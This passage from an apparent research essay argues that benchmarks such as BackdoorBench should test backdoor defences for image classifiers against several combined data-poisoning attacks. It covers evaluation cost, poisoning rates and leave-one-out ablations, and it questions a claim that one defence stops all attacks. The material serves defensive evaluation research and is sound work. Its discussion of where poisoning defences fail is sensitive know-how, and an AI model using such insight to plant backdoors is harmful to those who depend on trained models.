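Multi-attack tests require more evaluations, but the increase can be small for a large benchmark. BackdoorBench could add one training set with all 12 of its original attacks for each network, dataset and poisoning rate. With 16 defences, this would add $16 \times 5 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}280$ evaluations, an increase of about 11%. A small research group could start with the single attacks and the two combined conditions, and add pairs and triples only if the results differ.

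A test that combines several attacks does not need more poison than a single-attack test. The seven attacks that Alex and colleagues combined poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10, while three of the four recent defence papers above use 8% to 10% for a single attack. If critics object that a real training set would contain less poison, the objection applies to those single-attack tests too. Researchers can also lower the total, as Alex and colleagues did on ImageNet-1k.

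The plan keeps single-attack runs because they make it easier to find out why a defence fails, since fewer things change at once. If a defence passes those runs but fails when all seven attacks are combined, researchers can repeat the combined run seven times, leaving out a different attack each time. If the defence works again without the checkerboard attack, for example, that attack probably contributed to the failure.

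A more serious objection is that no deployed model is known to contain backdoors from several attackers. Nobody can therefore say how often the multi-attack setting occurs, and a developer has no basis for treating the combined result as the expected one. But the test does not depend on having several attackers, since one attacker can use several methods to improve the odds of success. For a developer who trains on data from many sources, a few extra runs seem worthwhile to find out whether a defence relies on facing only one attack.

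### What a single-attack test can still show

A single-attack test can show that a defence works against a particular combination of trigger, poisoning rate and target. It can also show which part of the defence matters, if researchers remove one part at a time and repeat the test. A defence that misses an attack when it is the only one present cannot be relied on against that attack. The defence might still stop the same attack when others are present, as happened several times in Alex and colleagues' tests.

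Broader claims need more evidence. Huo and Wolter conclude that only their method "can defend against all attacks effectively on all datasets". Their experiments support this for each attack separately, with one target class per dataset, but do not show what would happen if two of those attacks were in the same training set.
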